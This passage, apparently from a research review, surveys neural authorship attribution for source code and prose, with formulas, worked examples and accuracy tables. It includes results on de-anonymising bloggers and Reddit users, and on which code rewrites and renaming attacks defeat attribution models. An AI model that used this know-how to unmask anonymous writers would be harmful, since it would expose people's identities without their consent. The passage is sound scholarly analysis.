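Independent tests have also produced lower accuracy. In *Dataset characteristics for reliable code authorship attribution*, Abazari, Branca and colleagues report that an earlier replication by Simko and colleagues reached 88.2% with 20 contestants and 84.5% with 50. When Abazari's group tested the 2015 feature set on 1,033 Java contestants, it reached 61%. They used a different language and feature selection method, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that the result depends on details of the setup.

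The choice of contestants also helps the classifier, because anyone with nine solved problems has survived several rounds, and the 2015 results suggest that such people are easier to identify. Gong and Zhong (2026) add in *How challenging it is to identify real code authors* that contest programs solve simpler tasks than real projects, rarely depend on other complicated code and have one author each. Experiments on contest code can't test how well a classifier works when three people edit the same file or an employer imposes a style guide. Yemets and Horváth found that a model that did well on contest code performed at or below chance on student coursework.

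Another drawback of hand-built features is that each programming language needs its own parser and feature list. When Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tried Python with syntactic features alone, accuracy was 87.93% for 23 contestants but only 53.91% for 229. They expected layout and lexical features to help, but someone would first have to design them for Python.

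## Convolutional, recurrent and transformer models for source code

A neural network can learn its own features from signed code instead of relying on a hand-built list. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the products and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer gives each candidate author a probability. If the true author gets probability p, the usual training loss is −ln p, which is about 0.1 for p = 0.9 and 4.6 for p = 0.01. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the average loss.

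A neural network that learns features from code saves researchers the work of choosing them, but makes it harder to see which ones the model uses. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues could list the 928 features in their final model. With a network, researchers have to find out afterwards whether it relies on loops and nesting or on a comment that a programmer pastes at the top of every file.

### How a convolutional network processes a line of code

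A program first splits the code into tokens, which are small units such as `while` or `(`, and looks up an embedding for each one. A convolutional layer then slides a filter, a small block of weights, along the sequence. For a filter that covers h tokens at a time, the output at position i is

cᵢ = f(w₁·xᵢ + w₂·xᵢ₊₁ + … + wₕ·xᵢ₊ₕ₋₁ + b)

Here xᵢ is the embedding of token i, each w is a list of weights, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The function f is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0.

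Suppose each token in the line `while (k--)` from Ben's function has an embedding of just two numbers, the first high for variable names and the second high for `++` and `--`. Then `k` might be (0.9, 0), `--` (0, 0.8), and the other three tokens (0, 0). Suppose also that the filter covers two tokens, with w₁ = (1, −1), w₂ = (−1, 1) and b = −1.

| Tokens under the filter | Weighted sum | After adding b | Output |
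|---|---|---|---|
| `while` `(` | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| `(` `k` | −0.9 | −1.9 | 0 |
| `k` `--` | 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| `--` `)` | −0.8 | −1.8 | 0 |

The output is positive only where a name comes before the operator. For `while (--k)` it would be 0 everywhere. In the last part of a `for` loop's header, `k--` and `--k` do the same thing, so which one a programmer writes there is a matter of habit.

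A pooling step usually follows. Max pooling keeps the largest output, here 0.7, and discards its position, so the next layer receives evidence that the pattern occurs somewhere in the file. A real network learns many filters, and its embeddings are longer and harder to interpret. Filters have an advantage over n-gram counts because similar tokens have similar embeddings, so one filter can respond to `k--`, `i--` and `n++` alike.

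### How an LSTM carries information through a file

A filter covers only neighbouring tokens. A recurrent network processes tokens in order and passes a list of numbers from each step to the next, but in the simplest version early information tends to fade. Long short-term memory, or LSTM, is a recurrent design with a separate memory and three gates that control it:

- Forget gate: fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + U_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f)
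- Input gate: iₜ = σ(W_i xₜ + U_i hₜ₋₁ + b_i)
- Output gate: oₜ = σ(W_o xₜ + U_o hₜ₋₁ + b_o)
- Candidate values: gₜ = tanh(W_g xₜ + U_g hₜ₋₁ + b_g)
- New memory: cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ
- Output: hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

Here xₜ is the current token's embedding, hₜ₋₁ is the previous output, and training sets every W, U and b. The function σ maps a number to between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

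The forget gate sets the fraction of each old memory entry to keep, so a value near 0 erases the entry. The input gate sets how much of each candidate value to add to the memory. The output gate sets how much of the memory to include in the current output, and anything left out stays in memory for later steps.

Suppose one memory entry is 0.8 after several opening braces on new lines. At an irrelevant token, the gates might be f = 1 and i = 0, so the entry stays at 0.8. At a brace on the same line, they might be f = 0.5 and i = 0.5 with a candidate value of −1, so the entry becomes 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1.

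A bidirectional LSTM, or BiLSTM, runs one LSTM forwards and another backwards over the input and joins their outputs. A gated recurrent unit is simpler than an LSTM and has two gates.

### The first recurrent and convolutional systems

Alsulami, Dauber and colleagues (2018) applied both kinds of LSTM to syntax trees in *Source Code Authorship Attribution Using Long Short-Term Memory Based Networks*, which they had presented in 2017. An LSTM needs a sequence, and a tree can be turned into one by listing each node before the nodes below it. For example, the statement `s = 0` might become "assignment, name, number". Their models did not use function or variable names.

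The main Python test used 700 contest files by 70 programmers who had each solved ten problems. *Efficient Source Code Authorship Attribution Using Code Stylometry Embeddings* (Álvarez-Fidalgo and Ortin) reports that the BiLSTM reached 96% accuracy for 25 of these programmers and 88% for all 70. Bogomolov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2020) give the second figure more exactly as 88.9%. Hand-built syntactic features had reached 87.93% for only 23 Python contestants. The two tests used different people, but the BiLSTM had about three times as many candidates and was no less accurate, which suggests that it found useful structure the older features had missed.

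In 2018 Abuhamad, AbuHmed and colleagues, in *Large-Scale and Language-Oblivious Code Authorship Identification*, dispensed with the parser. Their system, DL-CAIS, starts from single words and runs of two or three words, and weights them by TF-IDF:

TF-IDF(t, d) = TF(t, d) × (log(N / DF(t)) + 1)

TF is the frequency of term t in file d, N is the number of files, and DF is the number of files that contain the term. With 9,000 files and natural logarithms, a term's frequency is multiplied by 1 if the term appears in every file and by about 5.6 if it appears in 90. The C++ printing command `cout` scored surprisingly high because only a few contestants used it.

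Abuhamad and colleagues' system keeps 2,500 terms per file and passes their weights through three recurrent layers and three ordinary ones. With 1,000 candidate programmers, this network alone attributed 86.2% of files correctly. The researchers therefore removed its output layer and fed the 800 numbers from the layer below to a random forest of 300 trees. The combined system was more accurate and handled far more candidates.

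| Candidates for DL-CAIS | Language | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 contestants, various years | C++ | 96% |
| 8,903 contestants, various years | C++ | 92.3% |
| 2,241 contestants, all from 2015 | C++ | 95.23% |
| 2,300 contestants, various years | Python | 94.67% |
| 745 programmers on GitHub | C | 94.38% |

The 2015 figure is the best evidence about style, because those contestants all worked on the same problems. Accuracy also stayed high over time, at 97.65% when the researchers trained the system on files from 2014 and tested it on files by the same 292 C++ programmers from the next two years. When they trained it on C++ and tested it on C, it correctly attributed 90.29% of files among 224 programmers. But C and C++ share much of their vocabulary, so someone who switches from Python to Java may be harder to identify.

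DL-CAIS also reached 93.42% accuracy for 120 programmers whose files had been processed with Tigress, the aggressive obfuscator. The training files had been processed with Tigress too, so an investigator would need to know which tool the author had used.

The recurrent layers in DL-CAIS probably contribute little to these results. A later paper from the group describes the input as a "one-step" sequence. The LSTM receives all 2,500 weights at once and starts with an empty memory, so it has no earlier input to use. DL-CAIS is in effect a deep network applied to weighted word counts, and word order can matter only within runs of two or three words.

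In the later paper, *Code authorship identification using convolutional neural networks*, Abuhamad, Rhim and colleagues (2019) introduced convolutional networks. They tried both TF-IDF and learned word embeddings, the latter of which preserve the order of terms. Their abstract reports 96.2% accuracy for 1,600 contestants and 95% for 745 C programmers on GitHub. The paper's highlights give 99.5% for the 1,600 contestants, so the lower number is safer. The abstract's figures are almost the same as those for DL-CAIS, so the choice of network seems to matter little on this kind of data, perhaps because word choice alone separates most authors.

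The GitHub figures need caution. The group used repositories with a single contributor and assumed this person wrote everything, although people copy code from elsewhere. They suspect copying explains why accuracy was slightly lower than for contest files. Their random sampling could also have raised accuracy, because files from one project share libraries and names. If some of these files are in the training set and others in the test set, a classifier can match the project rather than the author.

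### Pretrained code models

Those networks began with random weights and had only a handful of files per author to learn from. Newer systems start from a model that has already trained on a large body of code. Nearly all such models are transformers, which relate every token to the others through attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value, which are vectors that form the rows of Q, K and V. The length of a key is d. The model scores each query against each key, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The output for a token is the weighted average of the values. In Ben's function, attention can connect the `k` in `while (k--)` to the `k` in `v[k]` in a single step, whereas an LSTM would have to carry the information through every token in between.

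In pretraining, the model learns to fill in hidden tokens or predict the next token. Researchers then fine-tune it by adding an output layer for the candidate authors and training it further on files whose authors are known.

Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, fine-tuned seven pretrained models on six datasets, with a total of about 12,000 pieces of code by 463 developers. Three datasets came from Google Code Jam and two from GitHub. The researchers collected the sixth from LeetCode, a website that automatically checks solutions to programming exercises. For comparison, they trained an older network by Bogomolov and colleagues, which learns from paths through the syntax tree.

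The seven models averaged 96% accuracy on the contest and GitHub datasets but 67% on LeetCode, which has 198 authors, six languages and many short solutions. In the table below, attack success is the share of altered LeetCode solutions that a model no longer attributed to the true author.

| Model | Parameters | LeetCode accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-based network | – | 32% | 42.18% |
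| CodeBERT | 125 million | 60% | 17.83% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 125 million | 66% | 17.92% |
| ContraBERT_C | 125 million | 66% | 15.72% |
| ContraBERT_G | 125 million | 66% | 16.64% |
| UniXcoder | 223 million | 68% | 25.42% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3 billion | 74% | 28.74% |
| Code Llama | 7 billion | 69% | 56.57% |

Code Llama's results may be poor for its size because the team had enough memory to fine-tune only 0.24% of its weights.

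To explain the gap between the old network and the new models, Dipongkor and colleagues compared embeddings. They calculated the cosine similarity for every pair of test files, then compared the distribution for same-author pairs, P, with the distribution for different-author pairs, Q. Their measure was the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = ½(P + Q)

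The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. On LeetCode it was 0.666 for DeepSeek-Coder and 0.181 for the path-based network. On the GitHub Java files it was 0.992 and 0.924, and the older path-based network was nearly as accurate there as the newer models. Among misattributed samples the divergence was only 0.016, so code by different people looked about as similar as code by one person.

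The team concludes that the models learn real style rather than accidental correlations, but separation between developers' embeddings is not enough to show this. If each GitHub developer's files came from one project, embeddings that grouped files by project would separate the developers just as well.

### Short files and crowded languages

DeepSeek-Coder was much more accurate on longer LeetCode solutions. It correctly attributed 50% of solutions with up to 50 tokens, 63% of those with 51 to 100, 73% of those with 101 to 200, 76% of those with 201 to 500, and all of those above 2,000. Dipongkor and colleagues recommend at least 200 tokens for reliable attribution with the larger models, and Ana's nine-line function has roughly 60.

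There is no sudden failure at 200 tokens, though, and 50% is a long way above chance with 198 candidates.

Accuracy also varied by language, and not in the way that the amount of training data would suggest.

| Language on LeetCode | Authors | Share of samples | Average accuracy of the seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 142 | 62.19% | 64% |
| Java | 87 | 24.83% | 65% |
| Python | 29 | 6.77% | 74% |
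| C# | 4 | 2.02% | 94% |

Dipongkor and colleagues attribute the low C++ score to a lack of stylistic variety. Their example is an exercise in checking whether a number is a power of two. Most people choose the same fast method, which leaves little room for personal habits.

That explains some errors, but the number of authors seems a simpler explanation for much of the gap. A model that recognises C# has only four plausible authors to choose from. One person wrote 56 of the roughly 96 C# samples, so naming that person every time would be right about 58% of the time. The C# result is therefore weak evidence that C# programmers have more distinctive styles.

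### Tests with altered code

For the attack tests, the team used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to rewrite 4,072 solutions that at least one model had attributed correctly. It rewrote each solution once for each of 28 instructions, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop or removing comments, which made 114,016 rewrites. LeetCode accepted only 47,716 of them as working solutions. The team then used a parser to keep the 35,498 in which GPT-4o had made the requested change and no other.

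The most effective changes affected the most lines. They included removing comments or unused code, adding print statements, changing loops and reorganising functions. Every pretrained model except Code Llama was more robust to the changes than the path-based network, and the smallest models were the most robust.

To find out why, the researchers used integrated gradients, which estimates how much each token contributes to a model's answer. The path-based network relied almost entirely on comments and preprocessor lines, the instructions at the top of a C or C++ file that load libraries or define abbreviations. UniXcoder relied heavily on names, and Code Llama on keywords. The four smallest models relied on many kinds of token, so a single change left most of their evidence intact.

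These success rates probably understate what a determined author could do, since each test made only one kind of change. ALERT, an existing attack that uses the target model's inner workings to choose new variable names, succeeded 72% of the time on average against the five models it could handle, compared with 21% for GPT-4o's renaming against the same five. An anonymous contributor would rarely have access to an investigator's model, but may be willing to make more than one kind of change.

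### Attribution by prompting

Fine-tuning still needs signed training files for every candidate. Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, tested whether general-purpose language models could identify authors from instructions alone. They first gave eight models 200 pairs of C++ contest solutions and asked whether one person had written both solutions in each pair, which was true for half the pairs. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro were right about 89% of the time with their best prompts. Some others were useless, including one version of Llama 2, which labelled almost every pair "same author", and GPT-3.5, which almost always gave the opposite answer.

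The wording of the prompt changed the kind of mistake a model made. With a moderately detailed prompt, GPT-4o accepted 79 of the 100 true matches and 2 of the 100 false ones. With a longer list of things to consider, it accepted 94 true matches but also 24 false ones. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 88.5% to 85%, but an innocent programmer was twelve times as likely to be wrongly identified.

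For attribution, Choi and colleagues gave the two best models one to three samples from each of three to ten candidates. Half of the test files were written by people who weren't candidates, so the correct answer for those was "none of them". Gemini's best accuracy was 88.5% and GPT-4o's was 71.5%. Extra samples didn't reliably improve accuracy.

Hundreds of candidates would not fit in one prompt, so the researchers devised a tournament. They split 500 C++ authors from GitHub into 42 groups of at most 12, with one reference file per author. In each group, the model picked the author whose file was most similar in style to the unsigned one. The 42 winners formed four new groups, and the winners of those four groups were compared in a final round. This takes 42 + 4 + 1 = 47 prompts for each unsigned file.

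With Gemini, the true author was among the last 42 candidates for 92% of files, among the last four for 79%, and the final choice for 65%. GPT-4o's final accuracy was 66%. The approach reached 68.7% with 686 Java authors. Random guessing would be right 0.2% of the time in the C++ test and less often in the Java test. If an early round eliminates the true author, later rounds cannot correct the mistake. An investigator who stopped at the last four would still have a short list that contained the right person about four times in five.

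The GitHub files dated from May to October 2024, so the models are less likely to have trained on them than on the contest files from 2017. But Choi and colleagues took the GitHub files from single-contributor repositories and describe only a random choice of test files, so an unsigned file and its reference could come from the same project. The similarity Gemini found might then be in the subject or the libraries. Newer models may well do better on the same test, though, since both models date from 2024 and GPT-4o had already improved greatly on GPT-3.5.

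### Contrastive training for verification

A classifier with one output per author can't name someone who was missing from its training data. Contrastive training avoids this by teaching a model to compare. Each training example has an anchor file, another file by the same person and some files by other people. A common loss for one example is

L = −ln [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ⁻/τ)) ]

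Here s⁺ is the anchor's similarity to the file by the same author, each sⱼ⁻ is its similarity to a file by someone else, and the constant τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Suppose τ is 0.1, the same-author similarity is 0.8, and the other two similarities are 0.5 and 0.1. The loss is about 0.05. If the 0.8 and 0.5 are swapped, so that someone else's file is most similar to the anchor, the loss rises to about 3.05. Reducing the loss moves each person's files closer to one another and farther from other people's.

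In *CLAVE* (2025), Álvarez-Fidalgo and Ortin applied contrastive training to Python. They pretrained a small transformer on 270,602 files from GitHub, then trained it to compare contest entries by 61,956 programmers. CLAVE verifies authorship by measuring the cosine distance between the embeddings of two files. Its AUC was 0.9782 for programmers it had not trained on, and was 21.9% to 40% higher than those of pretrained code models. Pretraining on GitHub added only 1.8%, which suggests that most of its performance came from learning to compare programmers' code.

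Álvarez-Fidalgo and Ortin later used CLAVE for attribution. They tested it on 85 new contestants who had all solved the same seven problems, using six files from each for training and one for testing. The files were short, with a median of 21 lines. A support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between classes, correctly identified who wrote 92.3% of the test files from their embeddings. Choosing the nearest known file would have been right about 86% of the time.

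Training this last classifier took 156 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Most of the computation goes into learning to compare authors, which happens once. After that, an investigator can add a new suspect with very little computation. The two researchers have since presented ongoing work at PROMISE (2026), a software engineering conference, on combining evidence from sets of code samples. This could matter for an anonymous account with dozens of files when no single file is enough to identify the owner.

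### Style or shortcuts

There is good evidence that networks can use more than surface details. Alsulami's LSTMs worked without names or layout. Álvarez-Fidalgo and Ortin describe a 2020 system, FDR, that used syntax-tree features that don't depend on variable names and reached an AUC of 0.96 on 43 people absent from its training data. The contestants in the CLAVE attribution test all solved the same problems, so the classifier can't have relied on what the programs did.

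This evidence does not rule out the possibility that the models may be recognising authors by their templates. CLAVE learned to compare authors by training on contest entries, and matching contestants' templates would be an effective way to reduce its training loss. The distinctive terms that Abuhamad and colleagues plot for DL-CAIS include `include cmath`, which loads a mathematics library, `freopen`, which redirects input or output to a file, and `define pb`, which defines an abbreviation. All three are typical of a reusable contest header.

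Dipongkor and colleagues found that the most important tokens in one author's correctly attributed files overlapped by 84% to 94%, which they interpret as a consistent style. A pasted header would produce the same overlap. Integrated gradients can show that a model relies on a comment, but not whether the author writes such comments by habit or copied one into every file.

A contributor can easily delete a pasted comment, but a preference for a certain loop is harder to notice and more likely to turn up in another project. Good scores on held-out contest files don't show which of these the classifier relies on, because the same header appears in the training and test files. To find out, researchers have to test it on code written in a different setting, as Yemets and Horváth did when they moved CodeBERT from contests to coursework.

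## Neural models for prose on blogs, posts and email

Topic is harder to control for in prose than in contest code, because bloggers choose their own subjects. Researchers therefore look for features that depend little on the subject. Function words, such as "the", "of" and "because", appear in writing about anything. *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), a blog post by Arvind Narayanan, gives the example of "since" and "because", which are nearly interchangeable but which people use in different proportions. Punctuation and spelling are also useful, partly because prose, unlike code, doesn't go through a compiler that could reject a misspelt word. Character n-grams capture fragments of all of these.

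### Style and subject in one sentence

Here is an invented complaint from a web forum:

> The router went back because it kept dropping packets - which, honestly, is definately not what i paid for.

| Signal | Example | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Function words | "because", where "since" would also fit | Mostly style |
| Punctuation | A spaced hyphen used as a dash | Style, or the writer's keyboard |
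| Spelling and capitals | "definately", lower-case "i" | Style, unless software corrects it |
| Content words | "router", "packets" | Subject |
| Phrasing | "kept dropping" instead of "was losing" | Some of both |
| Character n-grams | "nate" from "definately", "oute" from "router" | Style in the first case, subject in the second |

Someone who complains about a router in one post and writes about gardening in the next will stop using "router" but will probably still write "definately". Relying on content words will also lead a model to the wrong person if a stranger complains about the same router. Counting character n-grams reduces this dependence on topic but doesn't remove it, because the model treats "nate" from "definately" and "oute" from "router" alike.

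### A test with 100,000 blogs

Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012), in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, tested whether stylometry still works with a huge number of candidates. They took three posts from a blog and tried to match them to the rest of that blog among 100,000 others. Their best method combined two non-neural techniques, a linear classifier and a nearest-neighbour search, which looks for the blog with the most similar feature values.

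This method ranked the right blog first about 20% of the time and in the top 20 about 35% of the time. A random guess would pick the right blog 0.001% of the time.

The more worrying result came from letting the classifier abstain when its confidence was low. Precision rose from 20% to over 80%, and the classifier still correctly identified half of the blogs it would have identified by always guessing (a recall of 50%). Out of 1,000 anonymous bloggers, a classifier that always guesses would name about 200 correctly and 800 wrongly, while one that can abstain would name about 100 correctly and at most 25 wrongly.

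However, the test posts came from the same blogs as the known samples, so the subject and platform usually stayed the same. Matching an anonymous blog to signed work elsewhere is harder.

### Predicting an author's next character

*Author identification using multi-headed recurrent neural networks* (Bagnall, 2015) describes a neural system built for that year's PAN competition. Each problem supplied one to five documents by one person, and the system had to decide whether that person had also written another short document. The known documents totalled only a few thousand characters, and a network trained on so little text would memorise it.

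Bagnall trained one recurrent network on all the authors at once, with a separate output layer, or head, for each. Every head predicts the next character. The shared layer learns the language as a whole, and each head learns how one author's choices differ from it.

The system measures how well a head predicts the disputed text by its cross-entropy:

H = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | earlier characters)

Here N is the number of characters and p is the probability that the head gave the character that came next. In Bagnall's example, a model reading "cat" gives "a" a probability of 55% after "c", which adds 0.86 bits, and then gives "t" 20%, which adds 2.32 bits. The average is 1.59 bits. If one author's head predicts a text unusually well, that is evidence that this author wrote it. Some texts are hard for every head to predict, so Bagnall subtracted each text's average score across the heads before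 ranking the scores.

The system came first overall. Its AUC was 0.89 for Spanish, 0.88 for Greek and 0.81 for English, but only 0.70 for Dutch, where six other teams did better. Bagnall attributed the Dutch result to a drastic difference in genre between the known and disputed texts.

During development, Bagnall once ran the system on the training problems with the recurrent layer mistakenly reduced to nothing, so it could use only how often each author used each character. The AUC was still 0.85 for English, one of the best training results for that language, and 0.91 for Spanish, which suggests that the recurrent memory mattered less than one might expect.

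### Convolutional networks on characters

*Character-level and Multi-channel Convolutional Neural Networks for Large-scale Authorship Attribution* (Ruder, Ghaffari and Breslin, 2016) uses the same kind of sliding filter that researchers later applied to code. The network has 100 filters for each of three widths: six, seven and eight characters. Max pooling keeps one number per filter, and a final layer turns these 300 numbers into a probability for every candidate, so the network suits only closed sets.

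The table gives the share of texts that the character network and a similar word network attributed correctly.

| Texts | Characters, 10 authors | Characters, 50 authors | Words, 50 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 93.1% | 88.1% | 82.5% |
| Tweets by celebrities and other influencers | 97.5% | 86.8% | 80.5% |
| Blog posts | 59.7% | 48.1% | 43.0% |
| Reddit comments on gaming | 58.8% | 37.2% | 20.1% |

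The Reddit row is the best guide to how well the networks recognize style because all the comments came from one gaming forum, which limits differences in subject. It has the lowest scores, and the word network's score is little more than half the character network's.

The email and Twitter scores are much less convincing. Ruder and colleagues left greetings and signatures in the emails, and a signature can contain the author's name. They also left hashtags and mentions of other users in the tweets, and every model did worse without them. These hashtags and mentions probably help explain why tweets, with a median of 19 tokens, were much easier to attribute than blog posts, with a median of 440.

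Ruder and colleagues also tested an older method that compares only the topics of texts. It attributed 90.0% of tweets correctly with ten candidates but 38.3% with 50. Topic can be enough to separate ten people with different interests, but it becomes less useful as more candidates share a subject.

*Convolutional Neural Networks for Authorship Attribution of Short Texts* (Shrestha, Sierra and colleagues, 2017) also treats each author as a class for the network to predict. *Siamese Networks for Large-Scale Author Identification* (2019) instead compares texts by passing them through identical networks. Characters again worked better than words as input, by a margin that grew with the number of candidates.

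### Author embeddings trained on Reddit

In *Learning Universal Authorship Representations* (2021), Rivera-Soto, Miano and colleagues used contrastive training, the method that CLAVE later applied to Python. Their model, LUAR, starts from a pretrained language model and learns to give similar embeddings to texts by the same Reddit user. They trained one version on a dataset of about a million users.

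LUAR reads only 32 tokens from each document and combines 16 documents per author. An investigator ranks the candidates by the cosine similarity of their embeddings to that of the anonymous text, or accepts any candidate whose similarity exceeds a threshold.

Training on writing by so many people should favour habits that stay the same when the topic changes. But *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023), which studies this model, says that fully separating style from topic may be impossible.

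LUAR also works outside Reddit. *PersonalBench* (2026) tested it on 5,000 pairs from a blog corpus, half of them same-author pairs. LUAR's AUC was 0.76 when it compared single posts and 0.96 when it combined five posts. A TF-IDF comparison had an AUC of 0.54 on single posts, barely above chance. An anonymous blogger with five posts is therefore much easier to match than one with a single post.

The model also still performs well. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), a version of LUAR was the best of six embedding models at telling 2,114 reviewers apart.

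### Probabilities and prompts

Hu, Zheng and Huang (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Authorship Attribution*, returned to Bagnall's idea of scoring a text by how well a model predicts it. They didn't train a head for each author. They gave a pretrained language model a sample of one candidate's writing, followed by a line saying that the next text was by the same author, and then measured the probability of the disputed text. If all candidates are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

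P(aᵢ | u) = P(u | tᵢ) / Σⱼ P(u | tⱼ)

Here u is the disputed text, aᵢ is a candidate and tᵢ is that candidate's sample.

In one example, a film review had a log-probability of −958.41 after one candidate's sample and −964.51 after another's. The difference is 6.10, so with natural logarithms the formula gives odds of about 446 to 1 (e^6.10) in favour of the first candidate. Those odds can't be taken literally, because the formula assumes that the sample is enough to determine an author's style, and a single film review plainly isn't.

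The ranking is still useful. Hu and colleagues ran 100 tests on each dataset, with ten random candidates per test and one sample per candidate. Using Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, they correctly attributed 85% of film reviews and 82% of blog posts, compared with 10% expected by chance.

Asking a model to name the author worked much less well. When Hu and colleagues used the probabilities from the chat version of the same model, they identified the right author 79% of the time on both datasets. When they asked it who the author was, it was right for 31% of reviews and 22% of blog posts. A poor answer from a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that the underlying model can't distinguish the authors.

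Wen, Guo and Zhang (2024) used prompts to test language models on *AIDBench*, a benchmark of research papers, Enron emails, blog posts, film reviews and newspaper articles. In one task, a model chooses which of two texts has the same author as a third. GPT-4-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, was right about 80% of the time for blogs and emails and 76% for film reviews.

Wen and colleagues also gave models the abstracts of 50 papers by five authors and asked which ones shared an author with a chosen abstract. GPT-4-Turbo's first choice was right 70% of the time. When they told it to ignore topic and concentrate on style, accuracy fell to 53%, which suggests it had been using topic. With five bloggers, however, the same instruction raised accuracy from 80% to 87%. Each figure comes from only ten groups of authors, so the differences could easily be noise.

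### When the topic or platform changes

The newspaper articles in AIDBench, all from the Guardian, allow a stricter test. Wen and colleagues paired articles by the same author on different topics, and articles by different authors on the same topic, so a model that relied on topic would get the answers backwards. GPT-4-Turbo recognised about half of the same-author pairs, as it had with blogs. But its precision and recall imply that it also accepted about 18% of the different-author pairs, compared with 5% for blogs, so controlling for topic mainly increased the number of people it would have wrongly identified.

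In *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank*, Agarwal, Barry and colleagues (2025) used a still harder test from HIATUS, a US intelligence research programme. The programme had people write in several genres, so that the unsigned text and its match always differ in both genre and topic, and there are tens of thousands of candidate authors. In one case, a system has to match instructions for making a curtain tie-back to the same person's news report on an earthquake. The wrong candidates include someone else's instructions for making a rug.

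The table shows how often each system ranked a text by the right author among its first eight results. The longer texts have a median of 581 words and the shorter ones 206.

| System | Longer texts | Shorter texts |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Embeddings of meaning | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| LUAR | 7.2% | 18.2% |
| Sadiri, an earlier system for this task | 26.0% | 34.0% |
| Sadiri-v2, first stage | 42.1% | 59.9% |
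| Sadiri-v2, both stages | 48.3% | 68.4% |

Matching by subject fails completely here, so the later systems must have learned something else about the authors. To keep Sadiri-v2 from relying on subject, Agarwal and colleagues trained it on the two least similar documents they could find by each of 197,559 people. Its first stage compares embeddings and keeps the best 100 candidates. The second stage reads the unsigned text together with each candidate and reranks the candidates.

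Correcting for topic can easily go too far. When Agarwal and colleagues trained the second stage only against wrong answers that resembled the unsigned text, it learned to reject any text on the same subject. Its score on the longer texts dropped to 34.8%, worse than the first stage alone.

Accuracy falls in such tests partly because the texts no longer share content words, and partly because people write differently in different places. An email has a greeting, instructions are full of commands, and a Reddit comment often takes its tone from its thread. Some habits that identify a person on one site are therefore missing on another.

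Verification is also harder when the training data come from a different platform, even if the two texts being compared come from the same one. *Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification* (2025) reports a verification score of 0.90 on Amazon reviews for a model trained on Amazon reviews, 0.81 for one trained on Reddit, and 0.75 for one trained on fan fiction. Overdorf and Greenstadt (2016) had already studied stylometry as a problem of domain adaptation, making a model trained on one kind of data work on another.

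### Text length, candidate numbers and current accuracy

Recent results vary too much to summarize with a single accuracy figure. The broadest test, *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026), compared 47 neural models on texts in ten languages. For each of 21,002 texts, a model had to find another by the same author among 21,808 candidates. The best model had a correct match in its top five only 25.8% of the time.

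Longer texts were much easier. The table shows how often one language model, Llama 3.1 8B, placed a correct match in its top five.

| Length in tokens | Correct match in top five |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 13.5% |
| 11–100 | 20.2% |
| 101–500 | 43.9% |
| More than 500 | 54.3% |

Part of this difference may come from genre, because text length varies with genre in the data. The best model's top-five score was 83.8% for research papers and 8.8% for reviews of films and other media. Because researchers tend to keep to one field, much of the score for papers may reflect topic.

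Huang and colleagues tested the models without training them for authorship, so a specialised system could do better than 25.8%. *STEB* (2026), a benchmark of style embeddings, shows how much such training can help. LUAR scored 75.7 out of 100 for finding texts by the same author, while Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a much larger general-purpose model, scored 35.2.

The best verifier on AuthBench had an AUC of 0.968 and an equal error rate of 7.6%, so it could accept 7.6% of false matches while missing 7.6% of true ones. At that rate, each search of the 21,808 candidates would wrongly flag about 1,650 texts.

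Adding candidates also lowers accuracy, though not always steeply. With 50 candidates, Hu and colleagues' method was right for 76% of film reviews, down from 85% with ten, and it ranked the true author in its top five 87% of the time. Ruder and colleagues saw a much larger drop on Reddit, from 58.8% with ten candidates to 37.2% with 50.

Identifying an author requires samples of each candidate's writing unless the model has already learned to recognize the candidates. In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution*, Habib, Adewumi and colleagues (2026) gave three open models a blog post and a list of anonymous author labels, with no samples. The best model's accuracy fell from 43.3% with three candidates to 8.0% with 15, close to the chance rates of 33.3% and 6.7%.

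The strongest current models can identify many authors whose writing was in their training data. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier models need only one text* that Claude Fable 5.2 named the account behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users without being given writing samples or a list of candidates.

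## Tests on coursework and real software repositories

In a programming contest, every file has one author, everyone solves the same problems, and a classifier gets about nine complete programs per person. Real projects and university courses rarely meet all of these conditions. Developers edit one another's files and tend to maintain one part of a program, so their code differs in what it does as well as in style. Students do solve the same problems, but they write little code and often start from code that the teacher supplied.

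### Fragments of shared files

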